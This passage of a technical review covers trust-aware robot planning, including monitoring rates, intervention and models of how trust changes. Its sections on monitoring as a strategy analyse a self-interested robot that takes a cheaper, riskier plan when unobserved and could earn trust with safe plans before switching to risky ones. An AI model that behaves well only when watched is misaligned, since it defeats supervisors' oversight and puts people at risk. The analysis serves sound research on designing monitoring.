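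Zahedi and Sreedharan also ran ablations, in which they changed the model's parameters to see how the policy responded. They used the four grid-map tasks and varied:

- the monitoring rate, either as one constant for all levels or as a rate that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed step per level
- the discount factor, from 0.001 to 1, with a supervisor who always watches, one who watches 20% of the time, and one whose rate falls from 0.875 to 0.24
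- the trust value they attached to each level, using the bottom, middle or top of its range
- the order of the tasks, with ten random orders

Most settings produced the policy from the user study, with explicable plans at the two lower trust levels and optimal plans at the two upper ones. Zahedi and Sreedharan conclude that the policy is very robust. It seems to hold under moderate errors in the monitoring rates, which is useful because a robot would have to estimate them. But the ablations did not vary the penalty for a stopped run, and in the worked example this penalty determines where the robot switches from explicable to optimal plans.

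In some extreme settings, the best policy does not begin with explicable plans. If nobody ever watches, the optimal plan has a lower cost and is just as certain to raise trust, so the robot should use it at every trust level. Task order can matter as much. In the worked example with $K=20$, moving the fourth task down to level 1 would make the optimal plan better at that level, because the explicable plan would have a cost of 500. The least trusting supervisor, who watches 72% of the time, would then see the strangest behaviour. A policy that begins with explicable plans therefore depends partly on giving the robot early tasks that it can do in the expected way at a reasonable cost.

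### Why the two levels can be solved separately

Because Zahedi and Sreedharan treat tasks as independent, a plan's cost does not depend on what the robot did before. The planner can therefore solve every task in advance and pass the trust layer a short table of costs and scores.

This separation saves a great deal of computation. Suppose a task has 20 facts that can each be true or false. A single model of trust and the task could have up to $4\times 2^{20}$ states, about 4.2 million, while the trust layer has four. Zahedi and Sreedharan report that the planning problems took 0.0125 seconds and the meta-MDP took 0.194 seconds. The separation also makes the parts easier to replace, since a better planner changes only the numbers in the table.

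The separation stops being exact when tasks depend on one another. Suppose the coffee robot has a battery with 20 units of charge and uses one unit per unit of cost. If it takes the explicable route at level 2, it has 8 units left for level 3, which is just enough for the optimal plan but too little for the explicable one, which needs 17. The choice at level 2 has therefore removed an option at level 3. The trust level doesn't include the remaining charge, so it is no longer enough to determine which plans the robot can carry out next.

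The obvious fix is to expand the trust layer's state to include whatever carries over. With 21 possible battery charges and four trust levels, there would be 84 states, and the planner would have to provide costs for each. This works for a battery but becomes unmanageable if the state must also include the positions of objects, which doors are open and everything the robot has explained to its supervisor.

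In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a program learns to solve a large problem by dividing it into subtasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes two standards for the resulting policy. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's solution is the best one given the solutions of the subtasks below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the hierarchy does better overall. Aiming for recursive optimality lets a program solve each subtask without considering the larger task it belongs to and reuse the solution elsewhere, but the resulting policy may perform worse overall than a hierarchically optimal one.

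The paper illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave one room by either of two doors and reach a goal in the next. Each move has a value of −1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the first subtask is only to leave the room, a robot that starts one move closer to the lower door will use it, which saves one move but adds four afterward. The programmer can correct this by assigning −2 to the upper door and −6 to the lower one, so that the subtask accounts for the moves still needed to reach the goal. The coffee robot's planner could do the same by lowering each plan's value according to how much battery it uses.

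These values are hard to find because they depend on the solution to the whole problem. The MAXQ paper describes a method from Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, updates the guesses and repeats. The method reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly may take as long as solving the undivided problem.

A subtler loss can occur even when tasks are independent. Two plans can have the same lowest cost while one looks much stranger than the other or leads the supervisor to step in later, after the robot has wasted more effort. A planner that minimises cost alone may choose either, but the two plans give the trust layer different costs and transition probabilities. The MAXQ paper notes the same problem with equally good subtask solutions and fixes an arbitrary order for breaking ties. A trust-aware planner could instead break ties by explicability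 score without increasing the plan's cost.

### Putting trust and the task into one model

With a separate trust layer, the robot can't react to anything the supervisor does during a task except stop it. If the supervisor looks up from the image labelling halfway through the coffee run, it would make sense for the robot to return to a normal-looking route. A model that includes both trust and the task's state can represent this change of route, and can also handle tasks that depend on one another.

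Chen and colleagues take this approach in the table-clearing task, treating trust as a hidden part of the state. *When To Seek Help* (2024) does the same for a robot that collects objects. The robot either tries to pick up each object or asks for help, while a supervisor monitors it and can intervene. The model distinguishes task complexity from trust, so it avoids the confusion in the four-level example. Most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly in complex tasks. Asking for help in complex tasks could raise trust, and the trust-aware policy outperformed the best policy that ignored trust. However, the robot has only two options for each object. A robot planning a whole route would face far more states and actions, a problem that using two levels avoids.

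A designer can also stay with one model and add a bonus for trust to the robot's reward. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) discusses this approach. It points out that a robot rewarded only for its task may end up with low trust, and describes a bonus that shrinks over time, so that the robot wins trust early and then keeps it. The paper also relies on a known result about bonuses of the form

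$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, such as the trust level. Over an endless series of steps, the discounted bonuses cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

A bonus of this form can help a robot learn faster, but cannot make it build more trust than its tasks justify. Other bonuses can, and the designer then has to decide how much task performance to give up for trust. The meta-MDP avoids this decision because trust matters in it only when it lowers the cost function. For the same reason, the meta-MDP leaves out any benefit of trust that isn't in the cost function, such as making the supervisor more likely to agree to use the robot next year.

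### Later models

In a book first published in 2022, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote that models of trust over repeated tasks were urgently needed, and noted that most of the interactions they discussed involved a single task. The meta-MDP followed a year later, and other models have since adopted parts of its two-level design. The trust-aware MDP in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) and *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) is probably the closest in its choice of state. In the 2024 version, a person and a robot search a town site by site, and the robot recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. The model's reward trades off lost health against lost time.

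Both papers use trust itself as the state. In the 2023 paper, trust is a number between 0 and 1, and a separate model gives the probability of each choice the person might make, given their trust and the robot's recommendation. The 2024 paper represents trust with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the same range. Using a continuous range avoids the sudden steps between four levels, but the robot's only decision in the town search is which of two recommendations to make, so it doesn't need a task planner.

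*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) also separates trust from task planning, but it models the system's trust in its own robots rather than a human's trust. The system classifies each robot as cooperative, suspect or adversarial, based on the information the robot provides and how it behaves. A planner then assigns work to the robots that remain available. Designers can use any planning algorithm, because the trust assessment affects only which robots the planner can use. The meta-MDP gets the same advantage from its table of costs and scores.

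*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) deals with repeated encounters, such as two vehicles merging into one lane. A robot that plans each encounter in isolation performs worse over time because people adapt to it. Unpredictable behaviour can help the robot keep influencing a person, but people trust transparent behaviour more. In a user study, people trusted BAIT more than controllers that pursued only influence, and BAIT avoided the loss of task performance that came with pursuing only trust. The result supports planning over a series of interactions, although BAIT balances influence against transparency, whereas a supervised robot has to weigh the cost of its plan against its supervisor's expectations.

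Sreedharan's later work moves trust back into the task model. *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026) considers a person who suspects a cleaning robot of wanting to steal valuables from a safe. An explanation is unlikely to reassure someone who doubts the robot's intentions, so the robot has to show through its actions that it means no harm. It can close the door to the room with the safe early on, so that it can no longer get in, or it can move away from the entrance as soon as possible and take another route to its goal. Participants in the user study preferred the robot that moved away, although that behaviour takes more computation to plan.

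Rani and colleagues generate the door-closing behaviour by changing the rewards in the robot's task model so that the robot incurs a large penalty for as long as it could still reach the safe. A separate trust layer could not generate this behaviour, since it receives only the cost and score of each plan, but it could choose when to use it. If the planner offered a reassuring plan alongside the explicable and optimal ones, the trust layer could select it for a suspicious supervisor and switch to a lower-cost plan once trust had grown.

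## How trust changes monitoring and intervention

The trust layer's choice of plan depends heavily on the monitoring rate at each trust level. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that this rate falls as trust rises and that nothing else affects it. In Muir and Moray's process-control experiments, operators who trusted the automation more monitored it less, which supports the first assumption, but the second is much harder to defend.

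### Estimating the monitoring rates

After each round of the grid-map game, participants answered four questions about the robot's predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. The resulting score gave their trust level for the next round. Every round after the first therefore has a trust level and a choice to watch or not, and the monitoring rate for a trust level is roughly the share of rounds at that level in which people watched.

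Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated the rates with Bayesian statistics. They started from a Dirichlet distribution with its parameter set to 1, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any data arrive. If people watched in $m$ of $n$ rounds at some level, the expected rate is then

$$\omega=\frac{m+1}{n+2}.$$

For example, 12 watched rounds out of 20 would give 13/22, or about 0.59. Zahedi and Sreedharan sampled from the distribution instead of using this formula, but the two methods should give almost the same answer. They fitted the rates to 88% of the data and left out the participants whose robot had followed the trust-aware policy, to avoid biasing the result towards their own model.

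The four rates were 0.721, 0.638, 0.523 and 0.233, from the lowest trust level to the highest. More than half of the total drop occurs between levels 3 and 4. When Zahedi and Sreedharan put these rates into the meta-MDP, they got the same policy they had used in the study.

The monitoring rates are in the expected order, but that doesn't show that trust caused the differences. A participant who labels images instead of watching learns only that the robot reached its goal, while one who watches an optimal plan may see the robot take a route that looks impossible. People who rarely watch are therefore more likely to keep a high opinion of the robot, so low monitoring can be a cause of high trust as well as an effect. If this explains some of the relationship, raising trust with explicable plans will reduce monitoring by less than the rates suggest.

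Each trust level had its own task, so the rate of 0.233 could reflect the task of carrying coffee from one room to another as well as high trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan removed participants who had watched in three rounds or fewer. If they did so before estimating the rates, the true rates are probably lower, especially at the highest trust level.

A rate of 0.523 may not describe any single person either. Under the game's scoring, a supervisor who wants the most points should always watch if the robot's chance of success is below 60% and never watch if it is above. If such supervisors had different opinions of the robot, their average rate of watching would decline gradually, even though each of them switched abruptly. A robot that works with one supervisor for months would do better to learn that person's habits.

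### Whether trust predicts monitoring

Research on other machines suggests that trust predicts behaviour less well than the meta-MDP assumes. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it. The correlation between the two across people was quite low on average. Making the automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence.

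Trust and dependence can also diverge within a single experiment. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people a colour-identification aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but trust did not differ between the groups.

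The results for monitoring are somewhat more favourable to the assumption than those for dependence. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments and found that people looked at an automated system less often when they trusted its performance more. They found no such relationship for trust based on how the system works or what its designers intended it to do. If a robot earns trust by explaining its purpose, people may therefore watch it as closely as before.

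Drivers of partly automated cars are a useful comparison because they supervise a machine and can take over from it at any moment. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people use an automated car in a simulator, with online videos available on a tablet. One drive had good weather, and the other had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves. In the bad-weather drive, drivers believed half their payment depended on how well the drive went.

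| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Share of time looking at the videos | 42% | 27% |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |

Trust, monitoring and intervention all changed in the direction the meta-MDP would predict. But a sensible driver watches the road more closely in heavy rain however much they trust the car, so the comparison can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of risk. Ebinger and colleagues also note that earlier driving studies disagree about whether trust and monitoring are correlated.

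In Sato, Chancey and Yamani's *Automation to autonomy* (2025), people's trust in an automated agent rose over time while their attention to the signalling system declined. This fits the assumption that people monitor an agent less when they trust it more, but people may also look less at a familiar display because they have learned to read it quickly.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, found that trust can rise without much change in monitoring. Their 45 participants each made five simulated city drives in a car that steered and braked by itself but required them to keep watching. Trust measured before each drive rose over the series, but drivers continued to look away from the road about 20% of the time. One group, which the car asked to take over in some situations, trusted it less than the other group did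 but looked away about as much.

The car's gaze warnings may explain this result. The car warned drivers when they looked away for more than 5 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within half a minute, so they could hardly watch much less as their trust grew. Individual glances away seemed to become longer, though Nkusi and colleagues did not test this change statistically. Workplace rules could have the same effect on someone supervising a robot. If an employer requires them to check every delivery, the monitoring rate depends on the rule.

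Evidence from real roads is less direct. In the four-week field trial in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, drivers paid less attention to the road with partial automation than when driving manually. In two of the three groups, distraction and hands-free driving became more common with use, and in the third they were common from the start. By contrast, an experiment in the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found that partial automation increased drivers' workload, possibly because they paid more attention to their surroundings. Neither result shows how much of the change in attention came from trust.

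Trust may also respond less to risk on the road than in a simulator. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, neither driving conditions nor conflicts between the driver and the car affected trust in the automation. Most studies also give drivers something else to do, according to *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026). This makes it hard to tell whether a driver who looks away from the road trusts the car or is just interested in the other task.

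None of these studies isolates the effect of trust on monitoring while holding both workload and risk constant. The simplest response is to let the monitoring rate depend on workload as well as trust. Take the third task in the four-level example, where the explicable plan costs 17, the optimal plan costs 8 and a stopped run costs 20. Suppose a supervisor at trust level 3 watches 80% of the time when idle and 30% when busy. On that task alone, the optimal plan has an expected cost of 17.6 with an idle supervisor and 11.6 with a busy one. The robot should be explicable when the supervisor is idle and follow the optimal plan when they are busy, although their trust is the same. If it used only the average monitoring rate of 55%, it would always choose the optimal plan.

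### Looking and stopping

A supervisor who looks at the robot still has to decide whether to stop it. If $\omega$ is the monitoring rate and $\sigma$ is the probability that a watching supervisor intervenes, the robot's chance of being interrupted is

$$P(\text{interruption})=\omega\,\sigma.$$

Zahedi and Sreedharan estimated $\omega$ from people's choices but not $\sigma$. In their model, $\sigma$ is 1 for any plan that isn't perfectly explicable, and trust affects only the timing. But a trusting supervisor may well let a strange plan continue. If supervisors at the top trust level stopped only half the strange plans they saw, their chance of interrupting would be about 12% instead of 23%. In Chen and colleagues' table-clearing model, the probability of intervention itself depends on trust.

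How early a supervisor intervenes also depends on how well they know the robot. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people four recorded runs of a robot exploring simulated tunnels. In each run, the robot ran into trouble, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per run by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Since everyone was already watching, the experiment measured only the decision to intervene.

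The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators. They reacted to obvious signs such as the robot standing still near a wall, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover. One experienced operator said afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited longer.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention. It explored significantly more with help from intermediate or experienced operators than alone, but novices' help made no significant difference. In one of the four runs, the robot did better without help. Its only serious mistake in that run came near the end, and few participants noticed it.

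The results suggest that a supervisor who intervenes early may not have little trust in the robot. A novice may intervene early because they don't know that the robot often frees itself. Explaining how it recovers could help a novice more than a series of explicable plans. However, the experiment didn't measure trust, so it can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from trust and how much from knowledge. The experienced group was also very small, and allowing only one intervention may have changed when people intervened.

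Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediate ones only 4.2. Most participants, particularly novices, preferred the robot to ask when it needed help. Being willing to step in doesn't guarantee that a person can do so effectively. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) notes that a driver may be willing to delegate to a car but unable to take back control, or may distrust the car and still be fully able to intervene.

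The late reactions in Nkusi and colleagues' experiment illustrate the same problem. At the end of the last drive, the car failed to slow down for a construction barrier and gave no warning. Of the 22 drivers whose car had never asked them to take over, 19 intervened only after passing a speed-limit sign 50 metres before the barrier, and 2 collided with it. These drivers had kept their eyes on the road about 80% of the time.

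### Estimating the tendency to override

A robot could estimate how often its supervisor intervenes instead of estimating trust. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) takes this approach for a person and an automatic controller that take turns controlling a machine. It defines the person's override propensity, $p$, as the probability that the person takes over when the controller hasn't asked them to.

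Suppose the automatic controller is in charge and human control would reduce future costs by $\Delta$. An attempted override costs $h$, for the effort of switching attention, and succeeds with probability $p$. A handover that both sides agree on always succeeds but costs an additional $a$. The expected savings are

$$\text{override: } p\Delta-h \qquad\qquad \text{agreed handover: } \Delta-h-a.$$

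An override is worthwhile if $\Delta$ is at least $h/p$. It is also at least as good as an agreed handover if $\Delta$ is at most $a/(1-p)$. Both conditions can hold only if

$$p\ge\frac{h}{h+a}.$$

With $h=0.3$ and $a=0.2$, the threshold is 0.6. If the person's propensity is 0.7, an override is the best choice when $\Delta$ is between about 0.43 and 0.67. If the propensity is below 0.6, an override is never the best choice. In that case, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the person or making it easier to take over.

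The controller can estimate $p$ by dividing the number of overrides by the number of opportunities, or by updating a running average:

$$\hat p_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\hat p_{\text{old}}+(1-\lambda)\,x,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the person has just overridden the controller and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=0.9$, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after an override and falls to 0.45 after a missed opportunity. A higher $\lambda$ makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect a change in the person's attention.

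Banik and Hovakimyan tested the switching rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target height. The rule had an average cost of 40.5, about 6% lower than constant human control (43.2) and 11% lower than constant automatic control (45.6). Their conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match these costs. A simpler rule that called in the human whenever the error was large had the highest average cost, 55.3. The "human" was another control program, and the switching rule was given its override propensity, so the test doesn't show how well the estimate would work with real people.

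Counting overrides avoids questionnaires, but it combines how often a supervisor watches and how often they intervene into one number. A propensity of 0.35 could describe a supervisor who watches 35% of the time and stops everything unusual, or one who watches constantly and intervenes 35% of the time. An alert might help the first supervisor but would give the second no new information. The trust layer also has to distinguish between them, because a strange plan can reduce a supervisor's trust only if they are watching.

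### Monitoring as a strategy

Besides reacting to what a robot does, a supervisor can influence it by choosing how often to look. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) analyses this choice as a game between a supervisor and a self-interested robot. It treats trust as the decision not to look at either the robot's plan or its execution, which is closer to what Lee and See call reliance.

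The robot in this game has a safe plan that every possible supervisor would accept and a risky plan that takes less effort but that only some would accept. It doesn't know which kind of supervisor it has. It carries out whatever plan it shows the supervisor, but it prefers to save effort. Sengupta and colleagues have in mind robots that a company rents out or that serve several supervisors. Such robots have reasons to save effort that no single supervisor shares.

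In their example, a robot has to bring an employee coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from the reception desk. The safe plan is to make two trips. The risky plan is to carry both on one tray, where the coffee might spill on the parcel. The supervisor can inspect the plan before the robot starts, watch the execution, or do neither. For a supervisor who considers the single tray unsafe, the costs are:

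| Supervisor's choice | Robot's cost, risky plan | Robot's cost, safe plan | Supervisor's cost, risky plan | Supervisor's cost, safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the plan | 23.54 | 17.80 | 1.835 | 0.95 |
| Watch the execution | 26.54 | 17.80 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Neither | 13.54 | 17.80 | 20 | 0 |

The robot's costs include 3.54 for making the risky plan or 3.80 for making the safe one. Carrying out the risky plan costs 10, and carrying out the safe one costs 14. If the supervisor inspects the risky plan and rejects it, the robot avoids the cost of carrying it out but receives a penalty of 20. If the supervisor stops the plan during execution, the robot receives the same penalty plus a cost of 3 for the first few steps.

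A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. No pair of fixed choices in this table meets that condition. If the supervisor never inspects the plan, the risky plan is better for the robot. The supervisor then does better by inspecting, which makes the safe plan better for the robot. But once the robot follows the safe plan, inspecting it wastes time, so the supervisor does better by stopping.

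If the supervisor accepts the single tray, the game has a stable pair of fixed choices, in which the robot uses the tray and the supervisor doesn't look. Sengupta and colleagues assume that half of supervisors accept the single tray and half don't, so there is a 0.5 probability that the game has no such pair.

Both sides could also choose at random. In that equilibrium, the supervisor inspects about 43% of plans and the robot chooses the risky plan about 5% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues reject this solution because the robot would still sometimes choose an unsafe plan. They want the supervisor to choose at random whether to inspect, but often enough that the robot always chooses the safe plan.

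### The trust boundary

The trust boundary is the least monitoring at which the robot still prefers the safe plan. Let $q_N$ be the probability that the supervisor doesn't look and $q_E$ the probability that they watch the execution. They inspect the plan the rest of the time, with probability $1-q_E-q_N$. The robot prefers the safe plan if the risky plan has a higher expected cost:

$$23.54\,(1-q_E-q_N)+26.54\,q_E+13.54\,q_N>17.80.$$

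Collecting the terms gives

$$10\,q_N-3\,q_E<5.74.$$

If the supervisor only inspects plans, then $q_E=0$ and $q_N$ must be below 0.574, so they have to inspect at least about 43% of plans. If they only watch executions, then $q_N=1-q_E$, and they have to watch about 33% of executions. Watching deters the robot slightly more because the robot has already wasted some effort when the supervisor stops it.

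Inspecting the safe plan still has a much lower cost for the supervisor than watching the whole execution, at 0.95 per look compared with 8. At the boundary, the average cost per task is about 0.40 for inspection and 2.62 for watching. Mixing the two has a higher cost than inspection alone. This advantage depends on the supervisor being able to spot the problem in a written plan and on the robot following that plan, as the game assumes.

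The calculation also requires the supervisor to commit to a monitoring rate. Once the robot has chosen the safe plan, the supervisor could save the remaining 0.40 by not monitoring at all, but a robot that expected this would return to the risky plan. A company could solve this with a fixed inspection rate that the robot's software takes into account, provided the robot can't predict which tasks the supervisor will inspect.

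A more serious problem is that the figures of 43% and 33% assume the robot knows its supervisor objects to the single tray, while the game assumes it doesn't. A robot that thinks half of supervisors would accept the tray expects only half the penalty from being seen. To make it choose the safe plan, an objecting supervisor would then have to inspect about 85% of plans or watch about 66% of executions. If the robot thought more than about 57% of supervisors would accept the tray, even inspecting every plan wouldn't be enough.

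A designer who controls the robot's costs has a simpler option, which is to add a penalty for breaking an unseen supervisor's rule. The risky plan costs the robot 4.26 less than the safe plan when nobody looks, so a penalty above 4.26 would make it prefer the safe plan without any monitoring. But the robot would have to know the rule, or at least be cautious when it didn't.

Basing monitoring on trust may be a poor strategy with a self-interested robot. At the highest trust level in Zahedi and Sreedharan's game, the monitoring rate was 0.233, below both thresholds. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it suggests that such a robot could win a supervisor's trust with safe plans and then switch to risky ones. In Zahedi and Sreedharan's model, the same switch is harmless because the robot's map is correct.

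### How people choose a monitoring rate

Sengupta and colleagues tested whether people find the boundary on their own. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to imagine supervising the delivery robot for an hour, when they could also earn money by grading exam papers. Participants saw the payoffs and decided how many minutes to spend on each activity. The experiment treated inspecting the plan and watching the execution as a single option, monitoring, and the best choice was to monitor for 0.327 of the hour, or just under 20 minutes.

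In the first of five trials, 5 participants chose almost exactly the right amount of monitoring. Another 18 monitored more than necessary, which kept the robot on the safe plan but cost them grading money. The remaining 9 monitored too little, so the robot chose the risky plan and failed. After each trial, participants learned how many points they had earned. By the last two trials, most monitoring rates had moved closer to the optimum, with very few below 0.25 or above 0.7. That range is still wide and includes rates at which the robot would choose the risky plan.

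Much of the improvement came from trial and error. Although 12 participants recognised that they were solving an optimisation problem, only 5 solved it at the first attempt. Fifteen participants earned high average scores but kept adjusting their monitoring, and sometimes cut it too far and lost heavily. Five others settled on a monitoring rate somewhat above the boundary.

The second approach makes sense for anyone unsure where the boundary lies. An extra minute of monitoring costs a minute's grading money, but monitoring for a minute too little can cause the whole delivery to fail. In the experiment, a mistake meant only lost points, and the next trial started afresh. A real robot's failed deliveries would have consequences outside the experiment, so trial and error would be a much less attractive way to find the boundary.

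When asked about a program that would provide an optimal monitoring strategy, 24 of the 31 participants who answered said they would follow the strategy, and 3 more said they would use it to check their own judgement. Such a program would need as inputs the robot's gain from the risky plan and the robot's estimate of how likely the supervisor is to object.

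## What makes trust rise and fall

The trust layer needs a rule for how each task changes the supervisor's trust. In the meta-MDP, a supervisor can gain trust from watching a plan only if the plan is perfectly explicable. Chen and colleagues instead learned the rule from data for their table-clearing robot. Three other kinds of rule are based on the robot's performance, its record, or the person's beliefs about the robot.

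| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well the robot is doing now compared with earlier | A score from 0 to 100 | How the robot does the task |
| Counts | Successes and failures so far | A distribution over trust, from 0 to 1 | How the robot does the task, and the order of events |
| Beliefs | What the person sees or hears, and which kinds of robot they think it could be | The probability that the robot meets an expectation | Reactions that don't follow from reasoning about the robot |

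### Performance

Williams and colleagues update trust at short intervals:

$$T_{k+1}=A\,T_k+B\,P_k+G.$$

$T_k$ is trust at step $k$ and $P_k$ is the robot's performance. $A$ sets how much earlier trust carries over, $B$ sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and $G$ is a constant. Williams and colleagues use a switched linear model, with one set of these numbers for good performance ($P_k\ge 0$) and another for poor performance, because a single set would give good and poor performance equally strong effects.

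A linear rule can also push trust past the ends of the scale. To prevent this, the model shrinks the effect of performance in the top and bottom 0.1% of the scale and moves trust back towards the middle. But if trust is exactly 0, every term in the equation is 0, so the supervisor would never trust the robot again.

The 51 participants supervised a team of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 km wide. They used a slider to spread the robots out, which made the search faster, or bring them together, which made it more thorough. Meanwhile, they solved subtraction problems and reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. Performance was the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate so far, so a team that found survivors at a steady rate counted as doing well.

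The slider made supervisors partly responsible for the result. A supervisor who chose a bad setting might blame themselves for a slow search, but the model would count it as poor performance by the robots.

Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person, to the whole group, and to three clusters of similar people. About 59% of participants were "ambivalent", gaining and losing trust at similar speeds. Another 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. These shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which add up to 49 rather than 51.

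The clusters depend only on $A$, and the values of $B$ complicate the labels. In the ambivalent cluster, $B$ was 2.7 times as large for poor performance as for good performance, so these people did not respond symmetrically. In the pessimistic cluster, both values of $B$ were negative. Taken literally, this means finding survivors faster lowered trust, unless it moved performance from poor to good. More likely, the performance measure did not capture whatever these people were reacting to.

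Williams and colleagues fitted each version to people's first full sessions, then compared the versions by their largest error for any person in the second. The population version did worst, and two of the three cluster versions, the pessimistic and optimistic ones, did better than the individual models. Williams and colleagues suggest that the individual models fitted the quirks of the first session too closely. But the largest error among 4 or 16 people will tend to be smaller than the largest among 51, whatever the model. The results support sorting supervisors into types over treating them all alike, but they don't show that types are better than individual models.

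### Successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a beta distribution with two parameters, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones. The predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

$$\text{trust}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Each success adds a weight $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a weight $w_f$ to $\beta$. Suppose that $w_s=20$ and $w_f=50$, the values that Guo and Yang use for illustration. A new supervisor with little experience and an old hand with ten times as much might both start at 0.60:

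| | Before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supervisor ($\alpha=60$, $\beta=40$) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Experienced supervisor ($\alpha=600$, $\beta=400$) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Trust therefore becomes steadier with experience. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability $r$, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s+(1-r)\,w_f}.$$

For a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, this is 0.78 with the weights above and 0.90 with equal weights. A supervisor who gives failures more weight than successes will never reach appropriate trust in such a robot, however long they work together.

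Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones with an imperfect threat detector and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To estimate each person's trust, the model used that person's ratings from the first 10 trials and every tenth trial after that, along with typical parameter values learned from the other 38 participants. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for OPTIMo. However, Guo and Yang ran OPTIMo without the data on people's behaviour that it normally uses, including their interventions.

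The model also requires a clear success or failure result right after each task, so it does not account for the coffee robot's choice of route.

### Beliefs about the robot

Zahedi and colleagues treat trust as a judgement about a specific expectation, $C$, such as "the robot will put the block in the bowl without wasted effort". The person has several models of the robot in mind and isn't sure which is right. Their trust rises with

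$$P(C)=\sum_{M}P(C\mid M)\,P(M),$$

where $P(M)$ is the probability they give to model $M$, and $P(C\mid M)$ is the probability that a robot of that kind would meet the expectation.

Suppose a person thinks a robot is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong robot can stack a heavy block 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, so $P(C)$ is 0.5. If the robot stacks the block, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is strong to 0.9, and $P(C)$ becomes $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If it fails, $P(C)$ falls to 0.18. An explanation can have the same effect as a demonstration, because it also changes which models of the robot the person finds plausible. But to predict these changes, the robot needs to know which models the person is considering.

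Zahedi and colleagues tested the framework with 123 online participants, who imagined that they were advising their company on whether to buy a robot. Participants read about the robot, completed a 15-question trust questionnaire, watched one video and answered the questions again. There were three scenarios, each with a favourable and an unfavourable video, and 18 to 22 people saw each video. The table gives the change in average trust, measured in standard deviations:

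| Scenario | Favourable video | Change | Unfavourable video | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Robot lifts a heavy block | +1.14 | Robot fails to lift it | −1.47 |
| Process | Robot puts the nearest purple block in a bowl | +0.97 | Robot clears away red blocks to reach another purple one | +0.65 |
| Purpose | Robot helps the participant's friend win a contest | +0.66 | Robot helps the friend's rival | −0.15 |

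All of these changes were statistically significant except the last. It seems strange that people would trust a robot about as much after it helped the wrong person. The questionnaire may explain this, because its "purpose" questions measure people's faith that the robot will complete its task, and a robot that stacks blocks well for a rival could still score highly on them.

### When a roundabout success raises trust

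The unfavourable process video is the most interesting case for trust-aware planning. Trust rose after participants watched it, although Zahedi and colleagues had expected it to fall. They had told participants that the robot should always use the easiest method, and the robot plainly didn't. Ratings of the robot's performance rose by 1.21 standard deviations, while ratings of its process barely changed (0.10).

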